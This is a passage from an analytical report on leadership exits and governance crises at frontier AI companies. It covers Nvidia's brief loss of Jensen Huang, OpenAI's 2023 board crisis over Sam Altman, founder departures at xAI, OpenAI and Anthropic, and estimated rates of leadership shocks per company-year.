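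*Ousted* gives no such rates for private companies worth a billion dollars or more. Uber and WeWork were both in that group when their founders were forced out, but without a count of comparable companies, we can learn little from two famous cases about how often this happens.

### Jensen Huang's eleven days away from Nvidia

Huang seemed about as secure as a chief executive can be without shares that carry extra votes. He had led Nvidia since its founding in 1993, and its chips had made it one of the most valuable companies in the world. Nvidia has only one class of shares, and he owned a few per cent of them. A constant rate of 0.17 a year would give a founder about a 0.4% chance of lasting 33 years, so leaders like Huang must face a much lower rate than average. They still face some risk, which in his case had little to do with the company's results.

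When Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, Colette Kress, finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job. Nvidia also made Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, the board's first chair.

Nvidia gave no cause for Jensen Huang's resignation. Huamani and Chan (2026), in the Associated Press article *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, reported that the directors unanimously accepted it after Huang admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback*, reported that the board had expressed confidence in him only days earlier. The night before he resigned, reports appeared of another alleged affair, with an employee who reported to him.

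Investors took the news fairly calmly at first. The shares fell as much as 14% when trading opened but closed only 4.34% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Two rival chipmakers, AMD and Broadcom, each rose more than 5%. The shares did much worse the following week, and Condon (2026), in *Nvidia's comeback bet*, put the total fall since 9 November at a third, as investors began to fear that an AI bubble was bursting. Some of that fall came before the resignation and some was market-wide, so only part of it reflects how much investors valued Huang.

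By then he was campaigning to return. Employees, investors and technology executives, including Elon Musk, signed a petition begun the day after the announcement. Huang wrote that he would be honoured to come back. Jones replied on the 17 November earnings call that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

Six days later, on 23 November, Nvidia announced that the directors had voted unanimously to restore Huang to all his posts, after talks that satisfied them about his candour. "Input from senior levels of the United States government" had also made them confident that he posed no national security risk. President Donald Trump said he had lobbied for the decision over the weekend. The shares rose 31.5% that day, by Condon's figures. Because they had earlier fallen by a third, they were still about 12% below their 9 November level (0.667 × 1.315 = 0.877).

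Several specialists in corporate governance condemned the reversal. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins University told Huamani and Chan that shareholders should demand a new board. Peter Cohan of Babson College said Huang had learned he could do anything he wanted. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School said directors stop being independent after about eight years, and five of Nvidia's ten had served longer than that. But the same ten people had accepted his resignation and then publicly refused to take him back, so long service alone doesn't explain why they gave in. The financial analyst Dan Ives told Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, that the board "knew it had no choice".

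At a company worth trillions of dollars, the first day's fall alone cost shareholders many times Taylor's $200 million, at least on paper. The directors of the largest AI companies have now seen such a reaction, and a board that expects one has a strong reason to keep a leader it would otherwise dismiss.

In *Ousted*, Aran and Pollman describe how staff, investors and the public push out founders who have the votes to stay. The Nvidia affair also fits their argument, though the pressure there worked the other way. Staff and investors helped bring back a founder who didn't have the votes to insist on returning. A head of state helped too, which is a kind of pressure *Ousted* doesn't include. Governments also take a close interest in frontier AI companies, and could press a board to remove a leader or reinstate one.

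A dataset should record both an exit and a governance crisis at Nvidia in November 2026, since the board and the founder's supporters disagreed in public about who should run the company. It is less clear whether the exit was forced. The board never said that it had asked Huang to go, but within a week he was offering to return, which suggests he had not wanted to leave. The episode may not be over. The board, Congress and California's attorney general are still investigating, and the board is looking for a chief compliance officer and has set up a committee on national security and export controls.

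### Rates by type of company

No study measures how often founders who control a large listed company leave the top job, which is the rate that matters most for AI. A reasonable judgement is 0.05 to 0.17 exits per company-year. The upper end assumes that the founders' extra votes make no difference, so they leave as often as other chief executives of large companies. The lower end assumes that the votes prevent about 70% of those exits, and that the rest are mainly deaths, voluntary departures and cases like Uber's. The table holds each rate constant for ten years, which is a weak assumption for the newly listed companies because researchers followed their founders for only three years.

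| Type of company | What the rate counts | Exits per company-year | No exit in ten years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed start-up | Founder leaves the top job | 0.05–0.17 | 18–61% | Range from the start-up studies |
| Newly listed, venture-backed | Any chief executive leaves | 0.18 | 17% | Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg |
| Newly listed, founder has few votes | Founder leaves the top job | 0.23 | 10% | Broughman and Fried |
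| Large listed company | Any chief executive leaves | 0.17 | 18% | Kaplan and Minton |
| Large listed company | Board openly dismisses the chief executive | 0.02 | 82% | Taylor |
| Large listed company under founder control | Founder leaves the top job | 0.05–0.17 | 18–61% | Judgement |

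## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back

In November 2023, OpenAI's board took five days to reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman. Nvidia's board took eleven days to bring back its chief executive in November 2026. On paper, OpenAI's board was much freer to hold its position, because nobody outside it could vote the directors out, as Nvidia's shareholders can.

### What the board could legally do

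OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and investors did not elect them. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in cash and computing credits, but it held only a minority stake in the for-profit company and had no seat on the board. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting.

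Six people sat on the board that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority required four votes, and Altman and Brockman would presumably have voted against Altman's dismissal, so the other four all had to agree.

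The board had shrunk after three directors left in quick succession. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year but had not considered it feasible. He was waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which came after the three directors left.

### Why the directors acted

When the board dismissed Altman, it said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*), but it gave no examples. Toner, a former director, first gave examples in public six months later, in an interview where she said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath in 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and added that she "was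 used to" the board not being told things (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*).

Some other examples concerned safety checks. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes how Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not profit from it.

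Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI that month, denied that the board had acted over a disagreement about safety. His denial is compatible with Toner's account, because directors who get false information about safety checks can't tell whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, whether or not they agree with those commitments.

Two senior executives had also complained about Altman. One of them, chief technology officer Mira Murati, had given him a written list of criticisms in September 2022, mostly about constantly changing priorities and his habit of going around her. In recorded testimony, she said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from review by the company's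 deployment safety board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, 2026). Yet she described her concerns as "completely management related".

Sutskever put the complaints into a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, who had asked him for evidence. He told the court that he had spent about a year gathering proof of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But he had said in his deposition that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked her accounts with the others involved. The memo and Murati's testimony are therefore largely the same evidence. Toner's examples about ChatGPT and the joint safety committee are more independent.

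A dispute over an academic paper brought matters to a head. In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot and appeared to criticise OpenAI for feeding the hype around AI. Altman began approaching other directors individually about replacing her. When they compared what he had told them, some concluded that he had misrepresented their views to each other, for example by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner to go. A person familiar with Altman's side told reporters that he admitted being "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board. Sutskever, who soon voted to dismiss Altman, partly agreed with him about the paper. He called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and said he had at one point supported Toner's removal.

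Toner's seat mattered because Altman's critics held four of the board's six votes, the minimum needed to dismiss him. If she had left and her seat had stayed empty, the other three critics would still have been a majority of the five remaining directors. But if an ally of Altman had replaced her, they would have been one vote short. This may help explain why they moved so quickly.

Altman denied the main charge, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He blamed "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyer named four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he disagreed with them, The Mendocino Voice reported.

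### What happened from 16 to 22 November

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Altman on a video call around noon on Friday, minutes before the decision took effect. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft had received almost no warning. Managers told staff in an internal memo that "malfeasance" was not the reason for the board's decision, which made the dismissal harder to understand.

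By Saturday, investors were campaigning for Altman's return. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without him and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. The directors still reportedly agreed in principle that day to resign and let Altman come back, but a deadline passed without a deal.

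That weekend, the board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". In a public reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner disputed this and denied having arranged the call with Anthropic.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati was planning to rehire them both, but the board replaced her with Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. The board said it "firmly stands by its decision" to dismiss Altman. When Altman texted Murati at about 2.30 on Monday morning to ask how things were going, she replied that they were "very bad".

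Later on Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Almost all OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides agreed terms on Tuesday night, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday 22 November. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former executive at the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined. The old board won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

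The directors gave in even though they could legally have kept Altman out for as long as they liked. Only four directors remained after they removed Altman and Brockman, so even when Sutskever changed sides, supporters of the dismissal had a majority of three to one.

### How staff, Microsoft and a share sale put pressure on the board

More than 700 of about 770 employees, over 90% of the staff, signed the letter, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. If they had resigned, OpenAI could not have hired and trained hundreds of specialists quickly enough to keep working on new models.

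The number of signatures probably overstates how many people wanted Altman back. The campaign was public, and anyone who refused to sign risked antagonizing Altman if he returned as chief executive. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The signatories focused on how the board had acted, writing that the process had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company".

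Staff can also use this kind of pressure against a leader. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) describes an internal dispute in which Brockman gave way.

Microsoft made employees' threat to quit much more credible. Quitting is normally a risk, especially for someone who doesn't know how many colleagues will follow, but Nadella offered to hire everyone, so employees could expect to keep both their salaries and their colleagues. Keeping that promise would have been expensive and would have gutted a company that Microsoft partly owned. But the offer only had to be believable for a few days, and Nadella probably preferred Altman to return to OpenAI.

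The prospect of staff following Altman to Microsoft also weakened the directors' reasons for holding out. Murati had texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply didn't want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). But if the staff had followed him, he would have carried on the same research at a company where the nonprofit had no authority. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that it was better to have Altman at OpenAI under some supervision.

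The third source of pressure was money. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. At that valuation, an employee who owned 0.01% of OpenAI would have held shares worth about $8.6 million. OpenAI wasn't listed on a stock exchange, so staff had few other chances to sell. Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

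Money and loyalty both gave employees a reason to sign, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Sutskever, who also owned shares, testified that he had not worried about them losing value. Each new signature gave other employees more reason to sign, because it made the company more likely to collapse, which made the shares of anyone who stayed less valuable and Microsoft's offer more attractive.

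In June 2026, Murati said at a conference in San Francisco that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, as 凤凰网科技 reported from Bloomberg's coverage. But in the remarks it quotes, she credits her own quick action. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* also reports her saying that the company would have "imploded" without her involvement. The two claims are close, because she worked for Altman's return. Her opinion carries weight because she knew the staff well and saw the crisis from the inside. But it also justifies her decision to change sides, and she might have helped to prevent a collapse by backing the board.

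### What the law firm and the court decided

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm collected about 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, mainly about the events surrounding the dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the investigation had found Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board, which also added three new directors.

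That conclusion doesn't clear him of the charge. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if his conduct doesn't oblige it to. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check whether the lawyers found the directors' examples accurate. Altman later said the new directors had heard the details orally, but someone involved in the review disputed this. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he couldn't judge the investigation itself.

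Musk's lawsuit made much of the evidence public. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, and his lawyers used the 2023 dismissal to argue that OpenAI's own board hadn't trusted Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and had taken part in discussions about a for-profit arm.

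An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman had deceived his board. Neither the review nor the trial settled that question in public.

### Did the board lack power, or did it use its power badly?

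One explanation for the reversal is that a board's formal power to put its mission before profit has little effect if the staff and investors can leave. In that case, other AI companies' boards will have the same trouble even if they are competent. Another explanation is that these particular directors prepared badly and then failed to explain themselves, in which case a better board could have made the dismissal last.

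There is plenty of evidence that the board prepared poorly. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced", and admitted that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors made Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend their decision. Toner testified that Murati would not stay in the role unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and did not see that the board needed her support to do so. Toner said Murati was watching to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors also began negotiating Altman's return within about a day, so everyone could see that pressure was working.

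The directors might have got a different result if they had published two or three concrete examples on the Friday, with Murati standing beside them. Altman may also have been open to a settlement, since he texted Murati during the crisis that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

The two executives who knew most about the complaints also changed sides, so the board's silence doesn't explain everything. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had supplied much of its evidence. Murati told Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" he couldn't be chief executive, but she also wrote that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Both seem to have decided that losing the company would be worse than keeping Altman. They may have faced that choice only because hundreds of colleagues who had heard no reasons were already preparing to leave.

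Some of the poor preparation was also hard to avoid. The four directors needed all four of their votes, and one of them, Sutskever, worked at the company Altman ran. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. If the directors had sounded out Microsoft, the investors or more executives, someone might well have warned Altman. A board with its own lawyers and a successor ready could have planned more in secret, but it could not have tested the staff's reaction without revealing its plan.

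Nvidia is a useful comparison because its board was far more experienced than OpenAI's. Its directors also said little about their reasons at first, faced a campaign by staff and investors, and reversed their position. Uber is a counterexample, because its investors pushed out Travis Kalanick even though he had more formal protection than Altman ever had. But Kalanick, unlike Altman, had both staff and major investors against him.

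The directors' poor preparation probably explains why they lost control so quickly. A better-prepared board might have held out longer or got better terms, but it would still have faced employees who had other jobs to go to and a lot of money at stake. A board can use its formal power much more easily against a leader who has already lost the support of employees and investors. A leader who takes risks with safety while making both groups rich is the hardest to remove, yet a board with a duty to put the mission first is supposed to be able to stop such a leader.

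## The record of leadership changes at frontier AI companies

Starting a count of leadership shocks from OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 would overstate their rate, because people forget the companies where nothing happened. To avoid this, a researcher has to choose the companies before looking up what happened to their leaders.

### Choosing the companies and the years

The narrow list consists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI unit, and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In 2026, all five were training some of the most capable models in the world. The wide list adds twelve developers that, at some point since 2021, had a wealthy parent company or raised more than $100 million to train their own general-purpose models. They are Microsoft AI, Mistral in France, Stability AI in Britain, five American start-ups (Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking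 Machines) and four Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax).

The narrow list's rate is too low because the list relies on hindsight. A company that lost its founders in 2024 and gave up on large models can't be among the leaders of 2026. The wide list's rate is probably too high, because the list leaves out quieter developers that meet its funding rule, such as Cohere in Canada, and the start-ups that come to mind most easily are often those whose founders left.

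Each company's record starts on 1 January 2021, or when the company or unit began if that was later. It ends on 30 November 2026 for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and on 31 December 2025 for all other companies, so the totals leave out anything that happened there in 2026. A record ends earlier if the company stopped trying to build leading models, as Inflection, Adept and Character.AI did in 2024.

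For a laboratory inside a larger company, the leader is the head of the laboratory. Interim leaders don't count, so the two people who briefly replaced Altman in 2023 don't add to OpenAI's total. A range such as 0–1 means that a careful researcher could either count the event or leave it out.

| Company | Years at risk | Exits from the top job | Forced exits | Governance crises | Founders remaining |
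|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow list** | | | | | |
| OpenAI | 5.9 | 1 (reversed) | 1 | 2 | 3 of 11 (end of 2024) |
| Anthropic | 5.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 of 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| xAI | 3.7 | 0–1 | 0 | 0 | Musk, but 0 of 11 others |
| Meta's AI unit | 2.8 | 1 | 0–1 | 0 | No founding team |
| **Added on the wide list** | | | | | |
| Microsoft AI | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No founding team |
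| Mistral | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Stability AI | 5.0 | 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 of 2 |
| Inflection | 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 (on the board) |
| Adept | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Most gone |
| Character.AI | 2.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Founder in charge |
| Moonshot AI | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Founder in charge |
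| Zhipu | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Founder in charge |
| MiniMax | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Founder in charge |

Several of these entries required judgement. Meta's entry starts in February 2023, when Mark Zuckerberg set up a generative AI group, which Ahmad Al-Dahle came to lead. In mid-2025 Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Al-Dahle lost the top job because the parent company's management reorganised the unit, which fits the definition of a forced exit. But he stayed at Meta, and the company never described the change as a dismissal.

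Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI in March 2024, after at least one investor had reportedly pressed him to leave. He said he was leaving to work on decentralised AI. Both accounts could be true, so the table leaves open whether he was forced out and whether there was a governance crisis.

Google DeepMind's count of governance crises is zero, although its leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence before the negotiations failed in 2021. The count excludes them because the two sides kept them private. Other laboratories may have had similar disputes that never became public.

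### xAI lost all eleven co-founders while Musk stayed in control

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers. Three had left by the end of 2025. A fourth, Greg Yang, stepped back to an advisory role in January 2026 because of illness, according to headlines on DoNews' *xAI*, a Chinese news page. SpaceX bought the company on 2 February, and the other seven left within eight weeks.

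Tony Wu, who led xAI's reasoning team, announced his departure on 10 February. Jimmy Ba resigned within a day, reportedly after tension over demands to improve the models, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Musk then told staff he was reorganising xAI into four teams. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

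One of the four teams was Macrohard, meant to build an AI agent that could do any office job. Its leader, Toby Pohlen, left before the end of the month. By mid-March two more co-founders and about a dozen senior engineers had left, and Macrohard was reportedly on hold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). The last co-founders to leave were Manuel Kroiss, who ran the first stage of model training, and Ross Nordeen, Musk's operations chief. Nordeen left on 27 March.

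Musk said the departures were part of a planned rebuilding, and told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. The Next Web argued that the trouble must have been organisational, since xAI had just received a $250 billion valuation and access to SpaceX's resources. That is plausible, but the takeover also made it easier to leave, because it turned the founders' xAI shares into shares of a company that was about to go public. Rivals were also bidding heavily for people like them, and Meta had reportedly offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years. It is also unclear how many of the eleven Musk pushed out.

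Eleven founders left xAI over about 29 founder-years (a founder-year is one founder working at the company for one year), a rate of 0.38 departures per founder per year. Carta's data on ordinary start-ups implied a rate of about 0.07. A researcher who counted only changes of chief executive would find nothing unusual at xAI before April 2026, because Musk ran it throughout.

The April changes at xAI are harder to classify. The finance chief left, and by early May Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at SpaceX, was in charge of xAI, according to *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026). Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company. xAI had one voluntary exit from the top job if Musk was the head of the laboratory until Nicolls took over, but none if Nicolls only manages it on Musk's behalf. In either case, nobody can drop a safety commitment at xAI against Musk's wishes.

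### OpenAI replaced most of its executives but kept Altman

OpenAI lost its founders over a much longer period. Six of the eleven had left by the end of 2018, before the period counted here begins. The researcher Andrej Karpathy returned in 2023, briefly restoring a majority, and left again in February 2024. Under a strict reading of the definition, his departure was a second loss of the majority. The totals below include it as a possible event, because one person's return and departure hardly amounts to a new upheaval.

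Two more founders left later that year, Ilya Sutskever in May and John Schulman in August. Brockman began a sabbatical in August, the same month Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that OpenAI was "suffering an exodus of senior talent." Murati resigned in September, and Brockman returned in November.

Altman then began to share the work of running the company. In 2025 he hired Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, as chief executive of applications. In his announcement, *Leadership expansion with Fidji Simo*, he stressed that she would report to him and that he remained chief executive of OpenAI as a whole.

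The arrangement did not last. 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) reports that more than a dozen executives left between January and late August 2026. In April OpenAI lost the head of its Sora video generator, the head of its science programme and the technology chief for business applications. Simo and the chief marketing officer went on medical leave. In May OpenAI still expected Simo to return, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, but in July she stepped down and became an adviser.

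Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reported that Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, had been covering for both Simo and Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer who had moved to special projects. Dresser left in August after eight months in the job. Lightcap announced his own departure the same week, after eight years at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the head of ethics, the head of safety and the chief futurist among that week's departures. Chris Malone, who ran the data centres, left later that month after a reorganisation placed his team under another executive.

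Most of these departures gave Brockman more to do. He took over the products when Simo went on leave, then the commercial side of the business, and by August the infrastructure teams reported to him too. This reversed what had happened in 2019, when Altman became chief executive and Brockman lost most of his management duties. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the applications, said he liked to say everyone reports to Greg at the end of the day. Brockman answers only to Altman, according to Parekh. He said "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant" on television to dismiss concern about the turnover.

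Axios attributed the changes mainly to strategy, and Parekh saw a deliberate attempt to turn a laboratory into an ordinary company before a stock-market listing. 24matins attributed some departures to illness and others to cuts to expensive projects. Strategy can explain Malone's exit but not Simo's.

None of this appears in OpenAI's row of the table. Counting chief executives works well as long as they make the decisions that matter. If Altman has handed Brockman the decision on when a model is ready for release, the table omits the most important change of 2026. It also wouldn't show whether a new chief executive had kept every senior manager.

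### Anthropic kept its founders until its listing

A group of OpenAI employees left in January 2021 to start Anthropic. Its prospectus names seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. All seven were still leading the company when its shares began trading in November 2026 (The Week, *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders*, 2026). Ben Mann, whom the company left out of the group that controls its votes, is also still there and jointly runs its experimental arm. Anthropic has therefore kept all its founders, whether or not Mann is counted among them.

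Anthropic kept all seven of its founders for 5.9 years, or about 41 founder-years. If each had left independently at Carta's rate of 0.07 a year, the chance of losing nobody would have been e^(−0.07 × 41), or about 6%. That makes Anthropic's record unusual, but not extremely so. The independence assumption exaggerates how unusual it is, because people who left one employer together are likely to make the next such decision together. For the same reason, a long run with no departures could end with several at once, as it did at xAI.

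Anthropic kept its founders and xAI lost its own, even though both companies' valuations rose enormously, so money doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's founders had already worked together at OpenAI and chose each other, whereas Musk recruited xAI's from several companies. Anthropic's founders also share power, while Musk held nearly all of it at xAI. With only two companies to compare, many other differences could be the real cause.

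The record also comes from the period when Anthropic's founders had the strongest financial reason to stay, because they could not easily sell shares in a private company. Anthropic has since gone public in the largest offering ever, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). On the day trading began, Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, and the same question applies to the founders. In Kaplan and colleagues' sample, chief executives left about three times as fast after a listing as before it.

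Anthropic has made at least one preparation for founders leaving. Dina reported that, under the terms in the company's prospectus, its seven founders can name successors in a confidential ranking. Outsiders therefore can't tell who would help decide the founders' votes if a founder died or resigned.

### When a larger company hires the founders away

Three of the exits on the wide list happened in almost the same way between March and August 2024. In March, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of Inflection's three founders, and most of its 70 employees. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. In June, Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, with much of his team, and licensed Adept's technology. In August, Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left in 2021 to found Character.AI, in a deal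 reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer purchases the start-up's shares, and competition authorities usually have to review a large purchase before it can go ahead. In a hiring deal, the buyer hires the founders and signs a licence with the company they are leaving. The company uses the licence fee to pay its investors, who might otherwise sue or block the deal. The start-up still exists afterwards, with a new chief executive, fewer researchers and usually a more modest plan. Regulators have begun to examine these deals as possible mergers. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection counted as a merger, although it let the deal stand.

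A hiring deal counts as a chief executive's exit and usually as the loss of most of the founding team. It isn't a forced exit, because the founders agree to it and often arrange it, and it isn't a governance crisis if the investors are satisfied with the payment. The effect on safety commitments can be drastic. Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight months later Microsoft had hired most of the people who would have carried out its commitments.

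These deals are still worth reporting separately. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were small companies facing training costs they could hardly afford, so their investors were willing to settle for a fee. No buyer could easily pay off the investors in OpenAI or Anthropic at their 2026 valuations. Including hiring deals at the 2024 rate would therefore overstate the risk for those two, but a forecast for a start-up with one model and eighteen months of cash should include them.

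Size protects a company from a hiring deal only while its valuation holds up, though. Microsoft's offer to employ Altman and all his colleagues in November 2023 was close to such a deal, and Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's models. The offer lacked a payment to OpenAI's other investors, who stood to lose a great deal. If a slump cut a large laboratory's value by nine-tenths, its investors might accept terms they would now refuse.

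Larger companies also hire founders one at a time, without a licensing deal. In mid-2025, after failing to buy Safe Superintelligence, Meta hired that company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and his co-founder Sutskever took over. Gross's departure counts as an ordinary exit. That October, Meta also hired Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. OpenAI hired two more Thinking Machines founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, in January 2026, two weeks after the count for that company ends. Thinking Machines had by then lost three of its six founders in its first year, one short of a majority.

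### Totals per company-year

The narrow list adds up to 23.3 company-years and the wide list to 56.7. A company can lose most of its founding team only once, so the rate for that event uses only the years before it happened. That rate also leaves out the Chinese companies, because their founding teams are harder to identify. The last row of the next table counts each episode once, even if it involved several kinds of shock.

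| What counts as an event | Narrow list: events | Narrow list: rate | Wide list: events | Wide list: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit from the top job | 2–3 | 0.09–0.13 | 7–8 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Exit, leaving out hiring deals | 2–3 | 0.09–0.13 | 4–5 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Exit that lasted | 1–2 | 0.04–0.09 | 6–7 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Forced exit | 1–2 | 0.04–0.09 | 1–3 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Governance crisis | 2 | 0.09 | 2–3 | 0.04–0.05 |
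| Loss of most of the founding team | 1–2 | 0.07–0.14 | 5–6 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Any leadership shock | 4–5 | 0.17–0.21 | 9–10 | 0.16–0.18 |

The rate of leadership shocks is nearly the same on both lists, at roughly one per company every five or six years, but the kinds of shock differ a good deal. Start-ups on the wide list mostly lost their leaders to bigger companies, while the narrow list had more fights over control, all of them at OpenAI. The other four companies on the narrow list had no governance crisis in 17.4 company-years, and their rate for any shock was lower, at 0.11 per company-year.

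Including hiring deals makes the largest difference to the exit rate. With them, leaders on the wide list left more often than those on the narrow list, and without them somewhat less often. Which quiet companies are included matters nearly as much. Cohere's founding chief executive was still in charge at the end of 2025, so including the company would add five company-years and no exits. Adding five companies like Cohere would reduce the lower figure for the wide list from 0.12 to 0.09, the same as the narrow list's.

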